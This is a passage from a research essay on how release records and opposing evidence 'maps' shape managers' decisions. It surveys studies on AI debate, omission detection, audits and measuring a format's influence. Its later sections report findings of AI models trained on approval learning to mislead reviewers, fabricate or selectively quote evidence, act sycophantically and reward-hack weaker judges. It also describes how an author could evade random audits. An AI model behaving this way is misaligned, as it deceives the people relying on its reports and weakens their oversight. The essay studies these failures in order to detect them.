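An opposing map is most useful if the side with the better case also writes the more convincing map. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, offer some support for this. They asked four models for their views on moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, and kept 145 that the models answered consistently. The models then debated each other before an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. All four were more persuasive when they argued for the view they had expressed.

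These questions had no right answers, so the result concerns belief rather than truth. The judge may also have shared the debaters' views. In debates, it picked the same answer to a question about 85% of the time, whichever debaters were arguing. When GPT-5 compared single arguments by the same model, it rated the ones that went against that model's own view as clearer and more relevant.

The models also often switched to the judge's side when they could choose a side and knew that the judge was likely to disagree with them. An opponent that is free to choose its position might therefore agree with the manager. Assigning the position prevents this, but a weak map could then mean either that the case against release is weak or that the model doesn't believe it.

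### Why the results differ

The studies are compatible. The first two measured whether hearing both sides improves accuracy on average, while Liu and colleagues measured whether style can still change a verdict after people have heard both sides. Debate can therefore improve average accuracy and still leave people open to manipulation.

The difference between human and AI judges is harder to explain. Carro and colleagues (2026) suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which would explain why well-informed AI judges gained little. They also suggest that debate may work best when the gap in ability between debater and judge is moderate. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to the debaters to learn from them, and Gemma 3 4B too weak to follow them. But people benefited even though their gap was presumably the largest, and the study did not vary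 the gap directly. If the first explanation is right, opposing maps should help a release manager who hasn't read the issue tracker, because they can supply facts the manager lacks.

All these debates used free prose, so they are only indirect evidence about maps. A structured map would leave much less room for jargon and padding, but it would also remove the rebuttals in which one side explains what is wrong with the other's case. The detective study is the closest to a pair of maps because both sides drew on the same fixed pool of evidence.

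### Multiplying two opposing records

In the running example, the advocate's record lists four favourable items and one unfavourable one, which gives odds of 8 to 1. Suppose the opponent's record lists four unfavourable items and one favourable one, all different from the advocate's. On its own it gives

2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8

or about 11%. A manager who multiplies the two records gets

8 × 1/8 = 1

which is 50%, the same answer as the full pool of six favourable and six unfavourable items.

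This works only because the pool is balanced. If it held seven favourable items and five unfavourable ones, the correct odds would be 2⁷ × (1/2)⁵ = 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Both authors could still write the same kind of record, and the manager would still arrive at 50%. Two lists of equal length make any dispute look even, as does a rule that demands equal numbers of items for and against, which helps the side with the weaker case.

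The manager learns more when the opponent can't fill its list. If the manager knows that the opponent searched all twelve items for faults and found only two, they can conclude that the other ten are favourable.

Removing the length limit solves the problem of lopsided pools. If each author lists every item on its own side, multiplication gives the right answer for any pool, as long as no item appears twice. But suppose the advocate lists all six favourable items and admits one crash report, while the opponent lists all six unfavourable items, including the same report, and concedes nothing. The manager gets

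2⁶ × 1/2 × (1/2)⁶ = 1/2

or 33%. By counting the crash report twice, the manager has penalised the advocate for being candid.

### Separate, merged and challenged maps

An organisation can give the manager both maps separately, combine them into one map without duplicates, or use a challenge step, in which the opponent receives the advocate's map and may only add missing items. The table shows the conclusion a manager who multiplies every item would reach if the advocate starts with the usual five.

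| What the manager reads | Six favourable, six unfavourable | Seven favourable, five unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| The advocate's record alone | 89% | 89% |
| Two separate five-item records | 50% | 50% |
| The same two records merged | 50% | 50% |
| The advocate's record after one challenge | 20% | 33% |
| The advocate's record after challenges and replies | 50% | 80% |
| Correct answer | 50% | 80% |

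A single challenge overcorrects because the opponent adds every remaining unfavourable item, while the favourable items the advocate left out are still missing. If the advocate can reply, and the two continue until neither has anything to add, the map ends up containing every item in the pool. These conclusions come from a calculation rather than an experiment, and they assume that both sides can search everything, that adding an item takes no effort and that the manager treats every item correctly.

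The challenge step corrects only omissions, because the opponent may only add items. It can't change the title "Minor issue", move a buried objection to the top level or point out that three entries describe one test run. The opponent could also split each fault it reports into many small entries, so someone else has to decide which entries are duplicates and how faults should be divided. A long exchange might leave the manager with sixty entries, most of them trivial.

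Separate maps show the manager where the authors disagree about wording, such as where one wrote "minor issue" and the other "data loss". But the manager then has to find the points that appear in both maps and may be swayed by which map comes first. It is hard to predict whether the first or the second map will benefit. People in the detective study did better when the truthful side spoke first, but the AI judge in Carro and colleagues' 2025 study favoured whoever spoke second when the debaters took turns.

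If someone merges the two maps, the manager no longer has to do this work. But the person merging them must choose one title, one position and one grouping for each item, and so gains much of the influence that the authors had. The merged map could keep both titles where the authors disagree, but the page would be longer and less tidy.

If several managers review the result, they should probably vote before they discuss it. In the science and technology debates, when the separate verdicts of small groups of people were combined and weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In groups that discussed the debate, the discussion did not improve accuracy.

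## Can software or a careful reviewer find what is missing?

An organisation without an opposing author has to look for omissions in another way.

A false entry is easier to catch than a missing one. A manager can check "The full test suite passed on Monday" against the test log, but has nothing to look up when a crash report has been left out. The same five-item record could come from a pool of five items or fifty, so a reviewer or a program can't tell from the record alone whether it is complete. They also need either the evidence pool or a model of what a complete record would contain.

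### Gaps are hard to see even with both texts

Language models can struggle to find omissions even when they have the original. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. On a scale that penalises both missed lines and false alarms, the best model averaged 71.2%, and no model scored above 40% on the code changes.

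The researchers then inserted stray lines at the same rate. Three models scored nearly 99.5% at finding these lines in poems and at least 86.2% in code, and their scores for finding omissions were 56.9% lower on average. Fu and colleagues suspect the attention mechanism, which relates each piece of text to other pieces, because a gap contains no text to relate to. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average, but placing one requires already knowing where the gap is.

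These scores are old, and *Croissant Tasks* (2026) notes that one of the leading models in the test is no longer available. An ordinary program that compares two files line by line would also find every missing line, but it wouldn't help much with a release record, because the record's entries paraphrase the evidence.

### Comparing the record with its source

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this harder case with notes of medical consultations. They checked each note against the transcript, then made flawed copies, each with one fact removed, added or altered. The main test had 293 omissions and 202 additions or alterations. AI judges read the transcript and a note, and the researchers measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the intact one. Guessing would give 50%.

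Across eight ways of asking a judge for a single overall verdict, the results were 79% to 94% for added or altered facts but only 50% to 63% for omissions. Rewording the question, taking several votes and optimising the prompt automatically did not produce a usable detector. The researchers got better results by replacing the open question "is anything missing?" with a series of narrow ones:

1. A model lists the important facts in the source without seeing the record.
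2. Another model removes facts that are duplicated or unsupported, and grades how serious it would be to lose each of the others.
3. A judge checks whether each fact appears in the record, and the system looks again for any that seem absent.
4. The software flags the record if a sufficiently serious fact is missing, and names the fact.

For the release record, the list from the issue tracker would include "issue 4021, a crash, is still open", and the judge would look for it in the record. Fox and colleagues also gave one model a single prompt to list the facts and check them, and let it reason. This approach cost about a tenth as much per note as the separate steps.

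| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One open question, yes or no | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| One open question, scored, averaged over eight runs | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Even the best method missed most of the omissions. If one release record in three lacks something important, about one in four of the records that the single prompt passes would still lack something important, so "no omissions found" should reassure the manager only slightly.

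Both methods failed when the fact missing from the evidence list appeared elsewhere in the note. An author could exploit this by leaving a crash off the list and mentioning it in passing in the rationale.

The comparison has limits. Fox and colleagues chose the flagging rules for the two better methods after seeing results, and the thresholds did not carry over to real notes from commercial products. The judges given the open question could not reason before answering. When asked for a score, a Google Gemini model that did reason flagged about 20% of notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of complete ones. Newer models with more time could do better.

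People may be no worse at finding omissions than at finding factual errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI-drafted messages to patients in which physicians missed most of both, catching about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors.

### Deciding which absences matter

Any useful record leaves out most of its source, so a detector also has to judge which omissions matter. When two leading models graded the importance of the same medical details without written criteria, they agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance, scoring 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A different pair of models graded a larger set of details using written criteria and reached 0.66. The criteria probably helped, but part of the difference may be due to the different models and details.

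Software can also learn from earlier records what clinicians tend to include. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) used 5,000 hospital admissions for which clinicians had written summaries. A language model labelled each of 2.9 million sentences in the patients' notes by whether the summary reflected it. The researchers then trained a smaller model to predict those labels. For a new admission, this model ranks the sentences by how likely a clinician would be to include them. An AI judge checks the top 100 against the AI-written summary, and the system reports the ones the summary doesn't cover.

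In a blinded review of 25 admissions, two clinicians each assessed the ten highest-ranked candidate omissions. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 per summary, compared with 3.3 for a system that asked a language model to judge importance. A check took under 20 seconds and cost 3 to 13 cents. The review doesn't show how many omissions the system missed.

A software company could train a similar model on its past release records. But the model would learn the habits of the people who wrote those records, including their bad habits. If the records rarely mentioned failed backups, the model would rank a failed backup as unimportant.

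### What an AI judge has to be shown

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, varied what a judge could see. Human annotators had marked errors in AI-written answers based on retrieved documents, and in the main experiment the judge had to find those errors. The errors were statements in the text, not omissions, so the results are only indirect evidence about finding what is missing.

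One example comes close to an omission. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the answer was that the retrieved passages did not allow an estimate, although one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The judge found nothing wrong in three attempts when shown only the answer, but flagged it when also shown the passages.

The experiment used 166 answers, 133 with marked errors and 33 without. The researchers tested all sixteen combinations of four choices: whether to show the question, whether to show the source, whether to list the kinds of defect to report, and whether the judge was a language model or a program that links claims to evidence in a graph. They measured each choice's contribution to the result by averaging its effect over every possible order of adding the choices.

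For the language model, the source accounted for the whole 32.2-percentage-point gain in errors found. The list of defects mainly reduced false complaints, by 3.59 per error-free answer, and showing the question helped with neither. The researchers did this analysis after the fact. They had predicted a ranking of all four choices, which proved wrong.

They also delivered the source in several forms:

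| Form of the source | Marked errors found | False complaints per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 92.7% | 3.36 |
| The 11% closest to the answer's claims | 90.8% | 3.73 |
| Numbered sentences, with a citation for every complaint | 92.2% | 2.88 |
| Evidence graph written out as text | 97.9% | 18.39 |

With the graph, the judge found the highest share of errors but made 5.5 times as many false complaints as with the full text. A manager would soon stop reading such reports. The method in the second row would be a bad way to search for omissions, despite its apparently good trade-off. A crash report that the author left out may not be close to any claim in the record, in which case the judge would never see it.

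A separate test of instruction-following gave the judge a fixed list of 25 types of requirement. With the list, the judge found 7.7 percentage points more of the violations, but its false-alarm rate rose by 19 percentage points, so it failed the standard the researchers had set.

Most of these results come from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and in the main experiment a small model decided whether each complaint matched a marked error. There is stronger evidence that giving a judge the source document helps. On 1,100 claims with human labels, the worst of three judges scored 77.5% with the source document, while the best scored 58.7% without it, not far above the 50% expected by chance. An organisation should therefore give its judge access to the issue tracker before paying for a stronger judge.

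### Checking for expected types of evidence

Comparing a record with its sources can't reveal evidence that nobody collected. If no one ran a load test, the build logs contain no result that the record could have left out. A checklist can expose this gap. Someone other than the author lists the types of evidence that a release decision needs, such as load tests, open crashes and a trial of the backup. Software then checks that each type has an entry or a stated reason for its absence, and a reviewer follows up on any type that has neither.

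An author can satisfy the list with the weakest item of each type, such as a load test with ten users. The list also can't show that the author reported only one of six crashes.

How specific the checklist is seems to matter. Fox and colleagues tested a judge that wrote its own checklist of about 25 items for each consultation. When it compared a complete note with one that had an omission, it scored the flawed note lower in 64.7% of pairs, hardly better than the 63.4% for the best open question. A method that checked about 62 individual facts reached 81.7%, but it flagged nearly every complete note unless the researchers adjusted its threshold. On another set of notes, checking about 39 facts worked as well as checking 62.

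Using a good earlier record as the checklist is riskier. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge a correct reference summary along with a news article, it wrongly flagged 70% of the correct sentences in other summaries, compared with 31% with the article alone. It probably treated anything absent from the reference as an error. An honest release record can also differ from last month's for good reasons.

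### Inferring gaps from related reports

When the source is out of reach, other accounts of the same events may suggest what is missing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning About the Unsaid*, built a system called OmiGraph for news posts. It works in five steps:

1. It collects the most similar articles from the previous few days.
2. It splits the post and the articles into short segments, which become the points of a graph.
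3. A language model compares the segments and describes what the post left out and why.
4. A neural network combines these descriptions with the links between segments.
5. The system adds the result to an ordinary misinformation detector, which labels the post real or fake.

The test sets came from 6,483 English and 39,066 Chinese posts. Adding OmiGraph to a standard text classifier raised its score (1 is perfect) from 0.711 to 0.753 in English and from 0.785 to 0.841 in Chinese.

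These scores measure how well the system recognises false news. The posts had no labels for omission, so nobody knows how many of the supposed gaps were real or deliberate. When the researchers had a language model invent the omitted information without any related articles, the English score was still 0.734 to 0.742, which kept more than half of the improvement. Much of the benefit may therefore come from patterns typical of false news.

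The instructions also told the language model that omissions are intentional. For a true post about a routine inspection of power lines, the model attributed what was left out to a wish to avoid public concern about power shortages. A manager who received such a report about an honest author could judge the author unfairly.

*SEPSIS* (Rani, Dalal and colleagues, 2023), an earlier attempt, is further from detecting omissions. It sorted sentences into types of "lies of omission", including speculation, bias, distortion and opinion. Four of the researchers labelled 5,100 sentences from an Indian newspaper's Twitter account and a fake-news collection, and software expanded these to 876,784 variants. The classifier scored 0.81 on the hand-labelled sentences and 0.87 on the expanded set. It never compared a sentence with a source, so it can recognise a style of writing but can't tell whether the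 writer left anything out.

A release record could use the graph idea more directly. If lost files come up in the support team's report, on the crash server and in the trial users' forum, but not in the record, a reviewer can ask why the record omits them. This works only if those sources are independent of the author.

### Random audits of the pool

An auditor can avoid searching the whole pool by drawing a few items at random and checking whether the record deals with each one. Suppose the release record has left out three material items from its pool of twelve, and the auditor draws four. The chance that all four come from the other nine is

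9/12 × 8/11 × 7/10 × 6/9 = 0.255

so the audit finds at least one of the three with a probability of about 75%. Seven draws would raise this to 95%. If only one material item is missing, four draws find it just 33% of the time.

Random audits are therefore better at catching widespread omission than a single hidden fault. In a pool of 1,200 items, four random draws have a 68% chance of finding at least one missing material item if 300 are missing, but only a 1% chance if three are. An auditor can sample high-severity issues more heavily, as long as the author doesn't set the severity.

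The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every material omission. If the auditor has only an 80% chance of recognising each one, the 75% falls to 63%.

An author who controls the pool can defeat the audit completely by deleting the three items first. The auditor then draws from nine items that the record handles properly and finds nothing, however many are drawn. If the author deletes only two of the three, four draws have a 40% chance of finding the last one. Controlling the draw is nearly as useful. About a quarter of draws miss all three items, so an author who can secretly repeat the draw needs about four attempts on average to get one that does.

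The auditor should draw items from a log that the author can't edit, and only after the author has submitted the record. The auditor should also check the log against something outside it. Gaps in the issue numbers can reveal deletions, and the crash server's count can show that some crashes never reached the tracker. These checks won't find a fault that a tester mentioned in conversation but nobody wrote down.

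## How can the influence left in a format be measured?

An audit can show that a record left something out, but not how much the omission changed anyone's mind. To measure that, a team has to show different valid records to different people and compare their decisions. The experiments described earlier mostly compared records or maps with prose, so they don't measure this effect.

### A protocol for paired records

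A team could test its own format as follows:

1. Choose a claim and freeze its evidence pool. Past releases work well, because the team already knows which versions turned out to be faulty.
2. Write two records from the pool that differ in one respect, such as the order of the entries or the title of one fault. Both must pass the format check.
3. Assign each reviewer at random to one record. Nobody should see both, because the second judgement would start from the first.
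4. Ask each reviewer whether they accept the claim and how likely they think it is to be true.
5. Give another group an exact copy of one of the records, to see how much the results vary by chance.
6. Give a further group the whole pool, in a different random order for each reader.

Suppose the groups give these (invented) results:

| What the group read | Accepted the claim |
|---|---|
| Record with the title "Data loss" | 52% |
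| Record with the title "Minor issue" | 64% |
| Record with the title "Data loss", repeated | 50% |
| The whole pool | 40% |

The title has a residual influence of about 12 percentage points, far more than the 2-point difference between the identical records. But even the plainly titled record produced more acceptances than the full pool did. A test with only the first two groups would not have shown this.

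Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, used a similar design with AI reviewers. They split transcripts from London's historic Old Bailey court into items of evidence and revealed the same items in two orders, one starting with items favouring the prosecution and the other with items favouring the defence. Every reviewer had seen all the evidence by the end, so only the order could explain a difference. The models were only partly insensitive to the order.

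### How many reviewers the test needs

The required number depends on the smallest difference the team wants to detect. For acceptance rates p₁ and p₂, the standard approximation is

reviewers per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the records have the same effect. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a change from 50% to 60%,

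7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01 = 384.2

so each group needs about 385 reviewers. A change from 50% to 70% needs only about 90 per group, but a change from 50% to 55% needs about 1,560.

Few companies have 770 managers, but fewer reviewers are needed if they state probabilities, which carry more information than a yes or no. If those probabilities have a standard deviation of 25 points, about 98 people per group are enough to detect a 10-point shift. Each person can also review several different releases, half of them in each version, so that a lenient reviewer raises both averages equally. Using several releases also shows whether the effect holds for more than one.

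Testing many features increases the risk of false alarms. If a team tests six harmless changes at the 5% level, the chance that at least one appears to matter is about 26%. Dividing the 5% threshold by six corrects for this but raises the required sample size from 385 to about 590 per group.

A result that is not statistically significant doesn't show that a format is safe. With 385 reviewers per group and acceptance near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 7 points either way. A team that wants to call a format safe should decide in advance how much influence it will tolerate, then check that the measured influence plus the margin of error falls below that limit.

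### How much reviewers vary on identical records

Human reviewers can disagree widely about the same document. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes a 2014 experiment in which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent 170 papers to two separate committees. In a similar experiment in 2021, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). For 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions. Reviewers who confer should therefore count as one reviewer in the test, however many of them agree.

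AI judges' verdicts vary too, even with settings meant to make them repeatable. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the same 50 pairs of answers ten times each. Its verdict differed between runs 6.4% of the time on average, and all the changes came from ten of the pairs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to be 95% likely to match the verdict from 50 runs. More runs reduce noise but not bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) points out that a judge that always favours whichever answer comes first would be perfectly repeatable.

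In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) offer a way to separate the effect of wording from a judge's own inconsistency. They gave 25 AI judges each item four times, twice with one instruction and twice with a reworded one. They then took the difference between how often each judge agreed with itself on the same wording and how often it agreed across wordings. The same method would work for paired records. If a judge gives the same verdict on 98% of repeated records and 90% of edited ones, the edit accounts for 8 points of disagreement.

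The subtraction can mislead when a judge is very noisy. A judge that agrees with itself only 70% of the time might agree across versions 68% of the time, and the 2-point gap would make it look robust. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret results for judges whose self-agreement is below 90%. The measure also doesn't show which version is accepted more often, so the team still needs to compare acceptance rates.

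### When AI judges can stand in for people

If an AI judge will make the real decision, the team can test that judge. Using an AI judge to predict how managers will react is cheaper than recruiting hundreds of people, but much less reliable.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.5, on 3,016 pairs of replies from a forum where people mark the replies that changed their view. The models judged which replies had succeeded. Their agreement with people was between 0.08 and 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Confident language and new ideas made replies more persuasive to people. Confident language did not affect the models' judgments, which favored replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also agreed with one another much more than with people, so a larger panel of models would probably repeat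 the same mistakes.

A simulation can also reproduce people's answers well but give poor estimates of what changes them. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three small models simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on climate messages. The models predicted individual answers about as well as simple statistical methods did, but their estimates of how much the messages changed the answers were off by about 9 points, twice the error of the simple methods. When the researchers chose the prompt that best reproduced individual answers, the estimates of the messages' effects got worse in eight of nine comparisons.

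A realistic simulated manager is not enough to measure residual influence. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that models can recover whether an effect exists and its direction, but not necessarily its size. The choice of simulator can also change which AI author looks most dangerous. In Moore, Goodman and colleagues' *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), the choice of simulator changed the ranking of AI persuaders.

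Formal tests can assess whether an AI can replace human raters. One, proposed in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025), requires the same people to rate every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws at least three human ratings for each item, replaces one with the AI's rating and measures agreement again. By default, the AI passes if the test can rule out a rise in disagreement of more than 10%. About 100 items are often enough. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%) with a standard prompt, and in 95 (47%) with the best prompt for each.

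A pass shows that a model rates items much as people do, but not that it reacts to a changed title as they do. The team should therefore test some record pairs on both people and the AI and compare the measured effects. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, 2026) describes statistical calibration, which uses such human data to correct the simulated results. In a simple version, suppose the AI estimates an average influence of 12 points across 100 pairs. On 20 randomly chosen pairs that people also reviewed, the average influence is 12 points for the AI and 7 for people. The corrected estimate for all 100 pairs is then 12 − 5 = 7 points, with a margin of error that depends mainly on the 20 human comparisons. AI judges can also help narrow down which features to test on people, although they may miss some that matter.

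### Average influence and the worst case

A paired test estimates the effect of one change. An author who wants approval can write many valid records and submit the most favourable one. Suppose the effects of a format's valid versions follow a bell curve around an average of zero, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The expected gain from choosing the best is

| Versions the author can compare | Expected gain from the best one |
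|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 10 | 7.7 points |
| 100 | 12.5 points |
| 1,000 | 16.2 points |

The average influence is zero in every row, so a team that tested only typical records would conclude the format was harmless. Cutting the standard deviation to 1 point would reduce the gain from choosing the best of 100 versions to 2.5 points. The spread between valid versions is therefore a better measure of a format's weakness than their average effect.

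These figures assume that the author knows each version's true effect. If the author tests 100 versions on 50 reviewers each, chance adds about 7 points of error to every result. The best-scoring version will appear to gain about 22 points but will really gain about 7, because part of its score was luck. A team looking for its format's worst case faces the same problem, so it should have an AI system search for the most favourable valid record, then measure that record's effect on new reviewers.

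Hackenburg and colleagues tried such a search in their 2025 study of political conversations. They trained a model to predict which replies would persuade, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidates at every turn. This made two open models 2.3 points more persuasive, but commercial ones only about 0.6 points more. They suggest that the commercial models' candidates may have been too similar to leave much choice. A tight format would aim to limit choice in the same way. They also estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination they tested.

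### Training on approval as a search

An AI system can learn to write the favourable versions without anyone asking it to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model writes many answers, a second model scores them by predicting human approval, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If reviewers more often approve records that call faults "minor", the model can learn to use the word without any plan to deceive. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that this kind of training increases agreement with a user's mistaken beliefs if answers that agree are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones.

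*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment. The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program. The models' training raised approval by 6 to 14 points but barely improved correctness. In one version of the story task, people accepted 47% of wrong answers before the training and 70% after it. For incorrect programs, acceptance rose from 30% to 48%. Some answers quoted the story selectively or invented evidence.

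Later work has weakened this result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code behind it. They found that the software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the scoring model never saw the stories. When they fixed these faults and switched to a newer model in one version of the story task, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming task, and they accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead.

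I would not treat the 2024 figures as estimates for normal training. But a scoring model without access to the story is in much the same position as a manager without access to the evidence pool, and the incentive to sound right is strongest in that position.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 doesn't depend on that code. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, models made favourable claims in 84.5% of cases where the truth was unknown and 67.9% of cases where it was unfavourable. Both rates were significantly higher than before RLHF.

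*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) resembles the release record more closely because it gave the model a fixed set of evidence. Two small models played the prosecutor in Old Bailey cases, and their reward depended almost entirely on how far they moved an AI juror towards conviction. With a sceptical juror, the final probability of conviction was 59% before one model was trained and 96% afterwards. Fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. Software could block many of these by requiring every entry to match an item in the evidence set. Misrepresentation of real evidence also increased, and that would be harder to catch.

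A critic can slow the process. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI judge's approval as the reward. As training went on, approval rose while accuracy fell. When a second copy of the model criticised each solution before the judge voted, accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% instead of 72.6%, and then declined much less. Without a word limit, the critic learned to win by writing at length.

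A team that trains its AI author on reviewers' approval should therefore repeat the paired test after each round of training, with reviewers whose verdicts weren't used in the training. It should also track how often reviewers accept versions known to be faulty. If that rate rises along with overall approval, the AI has become better at convincing reviewers without becoming more accurate.

### Which influence is unwanted?

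Some influence is appropriate, as when a manager reads about a serious crash and decides against release. To call an influence unwanted, the team needs a standard for what the reviewer should have concluded, and the choice of standard can change which record looks biased. Suppose 48% of managers accept the claim after reading record A and 36% after reading record B. If the standard is managers who read the whole pool, and 50% of them accept the claim, A looks fair and B too harsh. But A looks too generous and B fair if the standard is informed experts and only 35% of them accept it.

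The whole pool is the most natural standard because it removes the author's choice of items, but people who read everything can still misjudge the evidence. They may tire, count three reports of one test as three pieces of evidence, or give too much weight to what they read last. A good record should sometimes lead to better decisions than its pool does, and that improvement would count as an error under this standard.

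Experts are better at weighing technical evidence, but they may know things that are not in the pool. A difference between their verdict and the managers' therefore doesn't prove that the record misled anyone. Experts can also miss the same things, as the mechanics did when they overlooked missing branches in the car diagram, or disagree with one another as much as the NeurIPS committees did.

A third standard is opinion after structured deliberation. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) takes this standard from deliberative polls, in which organisers poll a random sample of citizens before and after they read balanced material, discuss it in small groups and question competing experts. This standard is appealing because people who disagree about the right answer may still accept the process as fair.

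Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six AI models. Most discussed policy proposals from earlier deliberative polls, while a control group talked about travel. Across 65 proposals, the policy discussions tended to move opinions in the same direction as deliberation in those polls had, and the travel conversations did not. Unlike the polls, the AI conversations did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. The six models had similar effects on opinion even though participants rated some as much more accurate and enjoyable than others, so a reviewer's satisfaction is a poor guide to influence.

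Deliberation doesn't entirely remove the author's influence, because somebody still selects the briefing material. *DeliberationBench* acknowledges this. It also acknowledges that polls go out of date and that an AI could sometimes inform people better than a poll does, and it advises against training models to match the polls. For a release decision, the company would have to organise the deliberation itself, perhaps with engineers arguing each side before a panel of managers, which would be too expensive for routine use.

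For past releases, the team can often avoid choosing among these standards by checking whether a record helps managers accept sound versions and reject faulty ones. This check requires many releases, because a good decision can turn out badly by chance. The choice of standard matters most for questions that no later event will settle, such as whether a new feature is worth a small risk of losing customers' data.
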